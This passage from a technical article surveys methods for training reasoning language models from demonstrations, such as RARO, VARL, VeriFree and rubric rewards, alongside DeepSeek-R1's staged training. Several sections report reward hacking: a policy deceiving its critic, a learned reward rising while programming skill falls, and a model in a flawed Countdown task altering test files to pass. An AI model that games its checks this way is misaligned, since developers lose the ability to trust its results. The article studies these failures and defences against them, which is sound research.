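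These rewards still leave an incentive to deceive the critic, because a wrong answer that wins earns more than a right answer that ties. Suppose matching the expert always produces a tie, which earns 0.6, and the critic picks a wrong answer over the expert's with probability f and otherwise picks the expert's. A wrong answer then earns f on average, so training favours matching answers only while f is below 0.6.

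To stop the cycling, RARO stores all past pairs of answers in a replay buffer. Half of the critic's training examples come from the buffer and half from the current batch, so the critic keeps training on old tricks. Cai and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems.

| Version | Accuracy on DeepMath |
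|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic gives a verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |
| SFT, for comparison | 35.7% |

Each figure has a standard deviation of nearly 2 points, so sharing one model between the two roles may not matter. But removing either the replay buffer or the critic's written reasoning erased RARO's entire lead over SFT. Without the buffer, the critic's rewards swung widely after about 300 steps, and the critic ended up labeling everything a tie. A critic that didn't write out its reasoning did the same. If every attempt in a group ties, they all earn 0.6, every advantage is zero and the policy stops learning.

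### How close RARO comes to checked answers

The table compares RARO with SFT and with RLVR on the same questions. Countdown here means combining four numbers to make 24. The last column shows how much of the gap between SFT and RLVR the inferred reward closes.

| Test and model size | SFT | RARO | Checked answers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 81% |
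| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% | 37% |
| DeepMath, 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% | 64% |

RARO did best on Countdown, where a critic can check an answer with a little arithmetic. On DeepMath, judging an answer often requires solving the problem, and the smallest model closed just over a third of the gap. These results fit the hypothesis that on-policy training helps most when recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

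SFT was at an unusual disadvantage in these tests because the demonstrations contained no reasoning, so it taught the model to answer immediately. On Countdown, SFT's accuracy was 40.7% whether the limit was 256 tokens or 4,096. RARO scored lower than SFT at 256 tokens, with 33.1%, but reached 61.3% at 4,096. DeepMath includes worked reasoning, but Cai and colleagues discarded it because their method isn't designed to use it. The results don't show whether RARO would beat SFT trained on long chains of thought, which developers were already using as demonstrations by early 2025.

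A better test of the critic is to compare RARO with another method that also trains on the model's own reasoning but needs no critic. Its reward is the probability that the model assigns to the expert's answer after that reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 49.3% on DeepMath with this method, and RARO closes about half of the gap between that score and the score from training on checked answers. On Countdown, however, the critic-free method reached only 2.2%, barely above the untrained model's 2.0%.

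The critic is also useful after training. Cai and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and had the critic choose between them in a knockout tournament. RARO solved 75.0% of the Countdown puzzles this way, compared with 71.0% for the RLVR model using the same procedure. However, the RLVR model had never trained as a critic, and a program that calculates each expression's value would choose correct answers more reliably than either model.

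RARO's extra compute was moderate, and it seems a smaller objection than accuracy or stability. Each training step took 15% longer than an RLVR step on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps to reach the same accuracy, because the critic has to learn to tell the answers apart before its judgments are useful.

### When the reward rises and performance falls

Training a reward model once and then leaving it fixed keeps the reward from changing during training, but it also gives the policy all of training to find the reward model's mistakes. This risk was one of DeepSeek's reasons for not using neural reward models to train R1-Zero, and the appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* includes an example from a reward model for helpfulness.

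To build the reward model's training data, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare each pair of responses four times, shuffling the order to reduce position bias. It kept only pairs with a clear winner, and made sure that winning and losing responses had similar lengths overall so that the model wouldn't learn to reward length. This left 66,000 pairs. Even so, in the run that DeepSeek charts, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell.

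The decline in programming skill could not be detected from the reward, which was rising. DeepSeek blames biases in the reward model, which the policy had learned to exploit. A simpler cause may also have contributed. None of the 66,000 pairs involved reasoning questions, and a model that trains for long on a reward for helpful conversation could lose programming skill without exploiting anything.

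DeepSeek's solution was to use preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final reinforcement learning stage. Over the whole stage, R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general responses that another model judges, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. A learned reward can therefore be useful for a short time, but if it is safe for only a few hundred steps, a developer can't use it to improve a model's reasoning over thousands.

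DeepSeek's reward model learned from comparisons, so the example is only indirect evidence about rewards inferred from demonstrations. R-AIRL provides more direct evidence. When Fanconi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Pro, the learned reward could rise without a lasting gain in accuracy, especially when the reward was denser. The critic's accuracy was no more reliable as a measure of progress, because a fall to 50% could mean either that the model had become as good as the expert or that it had learned to produce answers that the critic misclassifies.

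A reward can rank attempts well and still be a bad training target. The model trained with the dense critic collapsed to 38.4% on GSM8K, but using that critic to choose the best of 16 attempts raised the score to 55.7%. Given one correct and one wrong attempt, the dense critic scored the correct one higher about 71% of the time, slightly more often than the sparse critic, whose model reached 85.8%. Each critic judged attempts by the model it had trained, so their ranking rates aren't strictly comparable. But the results suggest that a developer can't tell whether a reward is safe to optimise just by testing how well it ranks a sample of answers.

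Neither method has been tested at the scale of R1-Zero's training. R-AIRL's models trained for 400 steps after the critic's warm-up, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. RARO's models normally wrote at most 2,048 tokens, while R1-Zero could write up to 65,536. The largest model in either set of experiments had 8 billion parameters. If learned rewards become easier to exploit as training continues, as *DeepSeek-R1* warns, these short runs may understate the problem.

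### The reference answer inside the demonstration

R-AIRL's labels depend on whether the model's final answer agrees with the expert's, which on GSM8K is the reference answer. A developer who can make that comparison already has a verifier and could reward agreement directly, as RLVR does. R-AIRL instead trains a network on the results of the comparison and rewards the model with the network's estimate. Its best results unsurprisingly come close to those from rewarding checked answers, without exceeding them.

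The network can do two things that answer matching cannot. It can choose among attempts at a new question with no stored answer, and critics trained on one dataset also helped choose among attempts at questions from another. It can also locate errors. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one wrong sign or number into each of a set of correct GSM8K solutions, then looked for the largest drop in reward from one token to the next. With Llama, that drop came within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. However, the critic had trained on the same kinds of inserted errors, so a model's natural mistakes may be harder to find.

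RARO's connection to answer checking is looser. On DeepMath, the critic is given the expert's short answer and the policy's, and can easily check whether they agree. If they don't, it has to work out which is right, because it isn't told which came from the expert. In one printed example, it compares two answers to a double integral, solves the integral itself and correctly chooses π. Most Countdown puzzles have several solutions, so matching strings would be a poor check, and the critic evaluates each expression instead. This is an advantage over answer matching, though a short program can do the same job without errors.

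The critic also didn't have to infer from the demonstrations that correctness was the goal, because its prompt for mathematical tasks includes the instruction to compare two answers and "determine which one is correct". Armstrong and Mindermann say someone must supply this kind of assumption, since behaviour alone can't reveal it. The Countdown demonstrations contained no mistakes that could have suggested another goal, because GPT-5 wrote them and the researchers discarded every puzzle it couldn't solve. The experiment shows that a critic can learn to apply a standard it is given, but doesn't show whether it can infer one from experts who make mistakes.

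Both sets of experiments also used a verifier to choose which version of each model to keep. The researchers tested saved versions on validation questions, which for mathematics meant checking the answers, and kept the one that did best. Such checks matter more for a method whose reward can rise without any gain in accuracy, and a developer with no verifier would have to choose the final model some other way.

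For tasks with short answers, inferring a reward usually gives the developer a less accurate version of a signal they already have. It also requires a critic, a store of old attempts and protection against collapse. Developers of reasoning models had concentrated on mathematics and programming, where they could avoid all of this by comparing answers or running tests. The successful experiments with adversarial reward inference for reasoning also came too late to influence o1 or R1-Zero. In 2024, the best available evidence was closer to Wulfmeier and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, in which the inferred reward had a correlation of only 0.17 with correctness.

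Poetry is the only task in either set of experiments without a correct answer to compare against. Cai and colleagues took about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, had GPT-5 write a short prompt for each, and treated the original poem as the expert's response. They asked GPT-5 to compare the models' poems with the originals for 256 new prompts. At 7 billion parameters, GPT-5 preferred RARO's poem to the original 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for SFT and 1.2% for the untrained model. RARO's win rate grew with model size, from 7.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 25.0% at 7 billion.

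This is the best evidence here that reward inference can do something a verifier can't, but no humans judged the poems. GPT-5's preferences may differ from human readers', and a model can learn to write the kind of poem that another model rates highly. The critic's standards were also unclear. In one printed verdict, it credited the winning poem with a "more static and inventive feeling". Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. On poetry, the critic's rewards, the policy's rewards and the validation score all oscillated, although the validation score rose overall. They don't yet know whether the oscillation reflects several equally good styles of poem or a fault in the training. They kept the version with the highest validation score, so they still relied on a judge other than the critic to decide when to stop.

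## What demonstrations still add when answers can be checked

A verifier for the question about the car's average speed gives full reward to any response that ends in 40, even if the reasoning switches languages halfway through or the answer comes without an explanation. Users care about qualities like consistent language and an explained answer. Writing a rule for each of these is hard, but a demonstration can show them all at once.

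### What R1-Zero's reward left out

R1-Zero's reward covered only accuracy and format, not how well it followed instructions or handled open-ended requests. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero scored 46.6% on IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, while the finished R1 scored 83.3%. On ArenaHard, where a version of GPT-4 judges responses to open-ended requests, R1-Zero scored 53.6 and R1 scored 92.3. R1-Zero's base model had scored 58.6% on IF-Eval, so training on checked answers seems to have made it worse at following instructions.

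R1-Zero's programming results were similarly uneven. Its Codeforces rating was 1,444, compared with 1,134 for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model with the same base. But on Aider-Polyglot, where models had to write their code as a list of edits, R1-Zero scored 12.2%, compared with 49.6% for DeepSeek-V3. Trouble with the required format may explain part of this gap. DeepSeek credits R1's later improvement on the test to demonstrations of software engineering and of tasks that need little reasoning.

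The ArenaHard gap may be partly due to how DeepSeek ran the test. To keep the judge from favouring long responses, DeepSeek showed it only the summary that follows the reasoning, and R1-Zero's summaries contained just the final answer.

### Rewriting R1-Zero's reasoning

To address this, DeepSeek added a cold start, a small round of SFT before reinforcement learning. It collected thousands of varied reasoning questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. Programs discarded responses with wrong answers, repetition or mixed languages. Human annotators then rewrote some of the remaining reasoning in a more conversational style. A language model used their versions as examples for rewriting more, and people checked the results again.

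DeepSeek-V3 also tidied the text, translated reasoning into the language of the question and wrote summaries. DeepSeek instructed the model to keep the summaries faithful to the existing reasoning, add no new steps and not try to solve the question itself. DeepSeek wanted to change how the reasoning read while keeping its substance, but acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential "beyond the limitations of current human priors". If so, rewriting it for human readers could remove something useful.

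The cold start also included very short answers to sums such as 1 + 1. A verifier gives the same reward to a correct one-line answer and a correct thousand-word one, so it doesn't train the model to be brief.

### What each version of R1 had trained on

DeepSeek published scores for three intermediate versions of R1, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1, which followed the cold start, scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version of DeepSeek's paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the lower score to the small number of cold-start examples.

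However, Dev1 is not R1-Zero with extra training. For both rounds of SFT, DeepSeek started from the base model, which gives the versions these histories:

| Version | Training after the base model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | 77.9% | 46.6% | 53.6 |
| Dev1 | SFT on the cold-start examples | 59.0% | 71.7% | 77.0 |
| Dev2 | Dev1's training, then reinforcement learning on checked answers | 74.0% | 72.0% | 73.2 |
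| Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3's training, then reinforcement learning with checked answers and learned rewards | 79.8% | 83.3% | 92.3 |

Dev1 had no reinforcement learning of its own, so its lower AIME score doesn't mean it lost what R1-Zero gained from that training. It is fairer to compare Dev1 with the base model, which scored 15.6% at the beginning of R1-Zero's training. A few thousand demonstrations raised that score to 59.0%, more than two-thirds of the way to R1-Zero's. They worked so well because R1-Zero's training had already done the compute-intensive work of finding reasoning that led to correct answers.

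Dev3 also had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it matched R1-Zero on AIME. It scored 4 points higher than Dev2, the model that generated most of Dev3's reasoning demonstrations. This is possible because DeepSeek kept only Dev2's correct responses, so Dev3 was trained on better answers than Dev2 typically gave. The comparison is weak, since 4 points on AIME is little more than one problem.

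The IF-Eval scores suggest that demonstrations can protect abilities that the verifier doesn't check. Reinforcement learning on checked answers lowered the base model's score from 58.6% to 46.6%. The cold start raised the same base model's score to 71.7%, and similar reinforcement learning then left it almost unchanged. Demonstrations account for only part of R1's lead on ArenaHard. The score there rose by almost 17 points in the last stage, when DeepSeek added learned rewards for helpfulness.

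R1 didn't beat R1-Zero at everything. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, R1-Zero scored 75.8%, Dev1 66.1% and R1 71.5%. The versions differ in too many ways to attribute the lower scores to the demonstrations alone.

A model can lose good habits from its cold start during later training. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same cold-start data as R1, and the model increasingly mixed languages during reinforcement learning on checked answers. DeepSeek therefore added a reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. With this reward, the model kept to one language. Its mathematics scores stayed about the same and its programming scores fell slightly, a loss DeepSeek accepted to make the reasoning readable.

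Developers can easily count how many words are in the right language, but they have no similar count for a clear explanation or a sensible layout. They therefore can't always add a rule to preserve what a demonstration taught.

### Smaller models trained on R1's solutions

The 800,000 examples that trained Dev3 were also useful for training other models. DeepSeek used the whole set to fine-tune six Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, without any reinforcement learning. The smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. It also had a higher Codeforces rating than GPT-4o, but scored well below it on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench.

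DeepSeek also compared this distillation with reinforcement learning applied directly to a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters.

| Training for the 32-billion-parameter model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| SFT on the 800,000 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |

The reinforcement learning run doesn't appear to have been unusually poor. Its result was close to that of QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's early reasoning model of the same size, and to the 50% that DAPO, an improved algorithm, later reached. The comparison between reinforcement learning and demonstrations shows that copying a strong reasoning model can be the better choice for a developer who has access to one, but it leaves out the cost of training the much larger model that wrote the demonstrations. Someone still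 has to train the first strong model, and R1's developers did that with a verifier.

Other researchers soon found that far fewer examples could have a large effect. *s1* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. *LIMO* (Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on about 800 examples. Both fine-tuned models solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems, although s1 had help from a program that added "Wait" when the model began to end its reasoning too soon.

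A thousand examples is a misleadingly small number in some ways. The s1 researchers chose theirs from about 59,000 candidates for difficulty, variety and quality, and Qwen's developers had already trained the starting model on a great deal of mathematics. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model scored considerably higher with 800,000 examples, though it started from a different version of Qwen2.5. A small set of demonstrations seems enough to get a capable model to reason at length, but a larger set seems to teach it more.

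### Which demonstrators are worth copying

These successes suggest that demonstrations can be useful even when the near-optimality assumption fails. R1 fails about a fifth of AIME problems on a single attempt, and DeepSeek admits that the model sometimes reasons far too long about simple questions. Its solutions are still good training material because they include the search that polished proofs omit.

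Imitation therefore works well only if the demonstrator is good at solving problems by writing out its reasoning. R1 is a suitable demonstrator because reinforcement learning rewarded it for text that led to correct answers, so it had to work out the answers in the text.

### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation combines a demonstrator's guidance with training on the model's own text. The smaller model, called the student, writes an attempt, and a stronger model, the teacher, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. The token's score is

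log(π_teacher / π_student).

Suppose the student begins to average the two speeds in the car question. If it gives the next token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the token's score is log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If the teacher instead gives it 0.9, the score is about +0.6. Training makes tokens with high scores more likely. The student therefore gets information about every token, including the one where it went wrong, while a verifier returns a single result for the whole attempt.

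The method is still imitation because the average score is highest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The student therefore also learns the teacher's mistakes. But the method needs no reference answers, and the student can learn from questions it never solves.

On-policy distillation can also take less compute than reinforcement learning. Alibaba compared the two on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. As with R1's smaller models, these figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher.

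### Aiming for the demonstrator's score

Demonstrations can also limit the damage from a flawed reward. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards from learned models, which a language model can exploit by writing unnatural text that scores very highly. Their method gives the model a target instead of asking for the highest possible score:

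reward = −(score of the model's response − score of the demonstration)²

If the demonstration scores 4, a response that also scores 4 gets the maximum reward of 0. Responses scoring 3 and 5 both get −1, so a model gains nothing by exceeding the demonstrator.

When Rita and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, maximising the score made the text unnatural. Aiming for the demonstrator's score kept the text about as natural as SFT did and was better than SFT at producing positive reviews. However, matching a score preserves only what the score measures. On summaries, the method matched the demonstrations' average score almost exactly, but its summaries averaged 138 tokens, compared with 40 for the demonstrations. The researchers had to add length as another target to bring the average down to 39.

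This approach adds nothing to a correctness check. If the demonstration is correct, its score is 1, and the formula gives 0 to correct responses and −1 to wrong ones, which is the same ranking the verifier gives. If the demonstration is wrong, the formula ranks wrong responses above correct ones. To preserve style when answers can be checked, a method has to use the content of the responses, not just their scores.

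### A verifier and a discriminator together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine a verifier with a discriminator like the one in GAIL. Their method, VARL, gives each response the reward

R = V × D

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the response and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the response is a demonstration. A wrong answer earns nothing, however good its style. Among accepted answers, those that resemble the demonstrations earn more.

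In each training step, the model writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts. The verifier checks them, the discriminator scores the accepted ones, and GRPO updates the model. The discriminator then trains only on demonstrations and accepted responses, so it doesn't learn to recognise wrong answers, which the verifier already rejects.

This can preserve variety as well as style. Suppose people who fix a bug make a small edit 90% of the time and rewrite the program 10% of the time. The best possible discriminator outputs D = ρ / (ρ + π), where ρ is how often a feature appears in the demonstrations and π is how often it appears in the model's accepted responses.

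| Small edits among the model's accepted fixes | Reward for an accepted small edit | Reward for an accepted rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.48 | 0.91 |

A model that rewrites too often has a strong incentive to make small edits instead, but once it makes almost only small edits, rewrites earn more reward. The incentives balance when the model makes each kind of change as often as the demonstrators do. An ordinary verifier doesn't adjust rewards this way, so if one style succeeds slightly more often, training can make the model use it almost every time.

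Damani and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For bug fixing, they used 22,000 faulty Python programs with human corrections and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. VARL raised the share of programs that passed their tests from 50% to 65%, about the same as RLVR. The RLVR model tended to rewrite whole programs despite being prompted not to, while VARL's edits were about as small as the human ones. Training on the demonstrations or the discriminator alone also produced small edits but improved accuracy only slightly.

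One of the printed examples is a program with two mistakes. It stores the result of a Python sorting command that returns nothing, and it uses the wrong symbol for powers. The SFT model corrected only the symbol. The RLVR model replaced the program with a shorter one that was also wrong. VARL's model corrected both mistakes and kept the rest of the program.

For story writing, Damani and colleagues used Reddit stories as demonstrations and a Gemini model's preference between stories as the "verifier", though this doesn't check correctness. A different judge, GPT-5.5, chose the starting model's stories over human ones 2% of the time and VARL's 22% of the time. RLVR did slightly better, but its stories were much less varied. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of the human stories, and around 30% were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the human ones.

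When the discriminator was given the full text of the stories, it relied heavily on length, and the model's stories swung between long and short. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier, so someone still has to decide which features of the demonstrations matter.

### Discouraging a known exploit

The third task was a version of Countdown with a deliberate flaw. The model had to write a program that solved the puzzle and return it with an unchanged test file. The verifier ran whatever test file the model returned, so the model could earn full reward by altering the tests. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the demonstrations, and 10% of them cheated this way.

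Under RLVR, a 3-billion-parameter model soon learned to alter the tests instead of solving the puzzles. VARL raised the share of puzzles the model actually solved from 20% to 60%, nearly the share achieved by training with a tamper-proof verifier, and the model cheated in only about 1% of its responses. Cheating increased early in training and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the model and gave it low scores.

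Multiplying the two rewards was important here. If the developer adds them instead, a response that alters the test file still gets at least 1 from the verifier, even when the discriminator is certain that the response isn't a demonstration. With multiplication, its reward is close to zero.

The cheating rate is lower than the method's theory predicts. If cheating appears in 10% of demonstrations but only 1% of the model's accepted responses, the formula for D gives 0.91 to a cheating response and 0.48 to an honest one, as in the last row of the bug-fixing example. An ideal discriminator would therefore encourage more cheating until the rate approached 10%. Training lasted only about 120 steps, which may have been too few for this to happen. It would be risky to rely on VARL to remove a bad habit that the demonstrations share.

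A simpler alternative is to start with SFT on the demonstrations, then penalise drift from that model during RLVR. Damani and colleagues tried this with penalty weights of 0, 0.001 and 0.01, and more than 96% of responses still involved cheating. They argue that the penalty did not prevent this because it compares individual tokens, and an altered test file can use much the same tokens as a legitimate one. A heavier penalty might have reduced cheating. In story writing, however, the heaviest penalty they tried already limited gains in quality, and the stories were still less like human ones than VARL's.

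Unlike ordinary reward inference, VARL doesn't need demonstrators who are near-optimal at solving the task, because the verifier judges that. Their other habits still have to be worth copying. VARL also has the instability of adversarial training. To control it, Damani and colleagues trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, included old responses in its training data and paused its updates whenever its accuracy reached 80%. Their models had at most 8 billion parameters and wrote no more than 2,048 tokens per response, so it is unclear whether the method would work for reasoning as long as R1's.

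## Tasks with no verifier

Much of the writing, advice and research people want from a language model has no answer a program could check. Cai and colleagues give analytical writing, open-ended research and financial analysis as examples. Readers may disagree about what makes an essay good. In other cases the standard is clear, but the result comes too late or costs too much to serve as a reward. An investment forecast may take years to succeed or fail, and testing a proposed chemical synthesis requires a laboratory.

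A task can have many acceptable answers and still be checkable. The numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8 can be combined to make 24 in more than one way, and a short program can recognise every solution. Checking becomes difficult when no program can recognise the acceptable answers, as with summaries of a news story. Even the correctness of a very short answer can depend on context. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) points out that whether 1 + 3.14 counts as equal to 1 + π depends on the question and the scoring criterion.

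### Standards that nobody has written down

One medical question in *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood has become dangerously acidic. The usual formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents. The reference answer includes this calculation but recommends only about 150, because correcting the imbalance too quickly can cause complications. A verifier that checked answers only against the formula would give full reward to an answer of 780.

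This preference for a cautious first dose does not appear in the question, but a developer could learn it from the expert's answer, which is the kind of inference IRL was designed for. In mathematics, a developer can discard the worked solution and keep only the stored answer, but discarding the demonstrations in medicine or essay writing would remove much of the evidence about what experts value. Cai and colleagues note that checkable tasks are relatively scarce, while many other fields have abundant expert answers, such as highly upvoted posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

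The evidence is still ambiguous because the bicarbonate answer fits both "give about a fifth of the calculated dose" and "always start with 150", which recommend different doses for a smaller patient. The near-optimality assumption is harder to defend here than in mathematics. People may upvote an answer for its wit or confidence, so its writer may be close to optimal at those rather than at being right.

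### How DeepSeek trained R1 on general requests

For tasks like these, DeepSeek relied on demonstrations and kept reinforcement learning short. For some of the 200,000 general examples in R1's second round of SFT, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a chain of thought before the answer, and human annotators checked the results. In one example from *DeepSeek-R1*, the user wants a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along", and the reasoning begins with the observation that this line suggests a twist. DeepSeek found that such reasoning made the model better at interpreting requests, including constraints on format. It omitted the reasoning for simple messages such as "hello".

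In R1's final reinforcement learning stage, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary. A separate safety model scored the whole response to each of 12,000 questions about harmlessness, including the reasoning, because harmful material could appear there too. DeepSeek had trained the safety model on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labelled safe or unsafe.

DeepSeek says that where it had no reliable reward, it used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. R1's training, for example, ended with 400 steps that used preference-based rewards. DeepSeek admits that for complex tasks without a reliable reward, "scaling up pure RL methods remains an open challenge".

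### Rewarding reasoning that makes the reference answer likely

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, replace the verifier with the model's own probabilities. In their method, VeriFree, the model writes a chain of thought z for a question x. A program then adds the reference answer y\* and calculates how likely the model was to write it:

reward = π(y\* | x, z)

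Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering 40 after a sound calculation for the car question, and a 2% chance after averaging the two speeds. The rewards are then 0.9 and 0.02. If 40 is the only string that counts as correct, a verifier would give the same average rewards to answers sampled after each piece of reasoning. Calculating the probability directly avoids the random variation from sampling answers.

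VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer, but weights this training by the probability the model assigns to that answer after its reasoning. If a chain of thought concludes that there are 7 apples and the correct answer is 6, that probability is low, so the model is trained only weakly to write 6 after that reasoning. Some earlier methods gave such cases full weight, which could train a model to give answers that don't follow from its reasoning.

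Zhou and colleagues trained on about 61,000 questions from many fields. On MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from law to physics, VeriFree raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training the same model with a second model as the verifier raised it to 65.9%. With smaller Qwen3 models, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

Every reference answer in this training set had fewer than seven tokens. Using an answer's probability as the reward works poorly when answers are long. If the model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Better reasoning that raises each token's probability to 0.91 makes the answer nine times as likely, but the reward is still almost zero. Using the logarithm of the probability as the reward avoids this, because it rises from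 about −21.1 to −18.9.

In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026), Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues compared the two rewards on short and long answers. On MATH, where answers are short, models trained with either reward did about as well as models trained with checked answers when they always chose the most likely next token. For long answers, they trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and about 50,000 responses to general instructions. The table gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the reference text. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time.

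| Model and task | Before training | Probability reward | Log-probability reward | SFT | Tokens of reasoning, before and after log-probability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 | 3.62 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 474 → 9 |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 | 3.27 | 2.77 | 2.77 | 226 → 5 |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 | 4.84 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 134 → 14 |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 | 3.66 | 2.44 | 2.44 | 84 → 17 |

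The models learned nothing about proofs from the probability reward. The log-probability reward matched SFT, but only because the models almost stopped reasoning, which turned the method into SFT. At the start of training, the reference answer tended to have a lower log-probability after longer reasoning, so the reward pushed the models to shorten their reasoning. Penalising short reasoning kept it long but made the results worse.

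More computing power might help. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that in a similar experiment, Tang and colleagues trained for about ten times as long and eventually beat SFT. Perplexity is also a narrow test. It measures how well a model predicts one particular proof, so a valid proof by another route could score badly.

These methods need a demonstration for every question, in the form of a reference answer. The reward rises as the model comes closer to predicting that answer, even if the answer contains mistakes. These methods also work poorly on tasks with many good answers. When Cai and colleagues tried a reward of this type on Countdown, where most puzzles have several solutions, the model barely improved.

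### Turning an expert answer into a checklist

Gunjal and colleagues use reference answers differently. A language model reads the question and its reference answer and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for a good response. A second model judges whether each new response meets them. In the simplest version, the reward is

(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. With a single criterion, "matches the correct answer", this is the ordinary RLVR reward.

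The bicarbonate rubric has seven items. Applying the formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents are essential, with a weight of 1.0 each. Three other items are important (0.7 each), one is optional (0.3), and the last is a pitfall, failing to mention the danger of overcorrection (0.9). Suppose a response makes the dangerous recommendation of the full 780 milliequivalents, and the judge gives it credit only for the formula, the working and the patient's details. It earns 2.4 out of 5.3, or 45% of the maximum reward. Training would still favour a safe answer with the same working, but it might favour this response over a safe answer with no working.

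Another version avoids fixed weights by giving the judge the whole rubric and having it assign one overall score out of ten. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, using GRPO with 16 responses per question. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The table compares training signals on 1,000 held-out conversations.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
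|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's score after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Extracting criteria from expert answers worked far better than copying the answers. This comes close to what IRL aimed to do, since it treats a demonstration as evidence of a standard and then trains the model on its own attempts. But the model that writes the rubrics already has extensive knowledge of what makes a good answer. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics without reference answers, the trained model still reached 34.2%, not far below the best result.

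The reference answer may contribute little to the criteria. In one chemistry example, it is a single sentence stating that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The model wrote seven criteria, most of which must have come from the question or from what the model already knew. One of them rewards an explanation of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" in the question. A response might lose marks for pointing out the mistake.

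GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards in training and graded the HealthBench responses afterwards, so part of the improvement may come from a better fit to that judge's preferences. Rubrics also helped on the multiple-choice science questions of GPQA Diamond, where a judge's preferences matter little, but the relative gain over a judge without a rubric was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

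Small differences between rubrics matter little. Removing the labels that marked some criteria as more important than others raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Giving each question its own criteria did matter, because a fixed list with items such as "the response is concise" did worse. Gunjal and colleagues also found it hard to generate useful pitfall criteria, since someone has to anticipate how a model will go wrong.

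### Choosing the better of two responses

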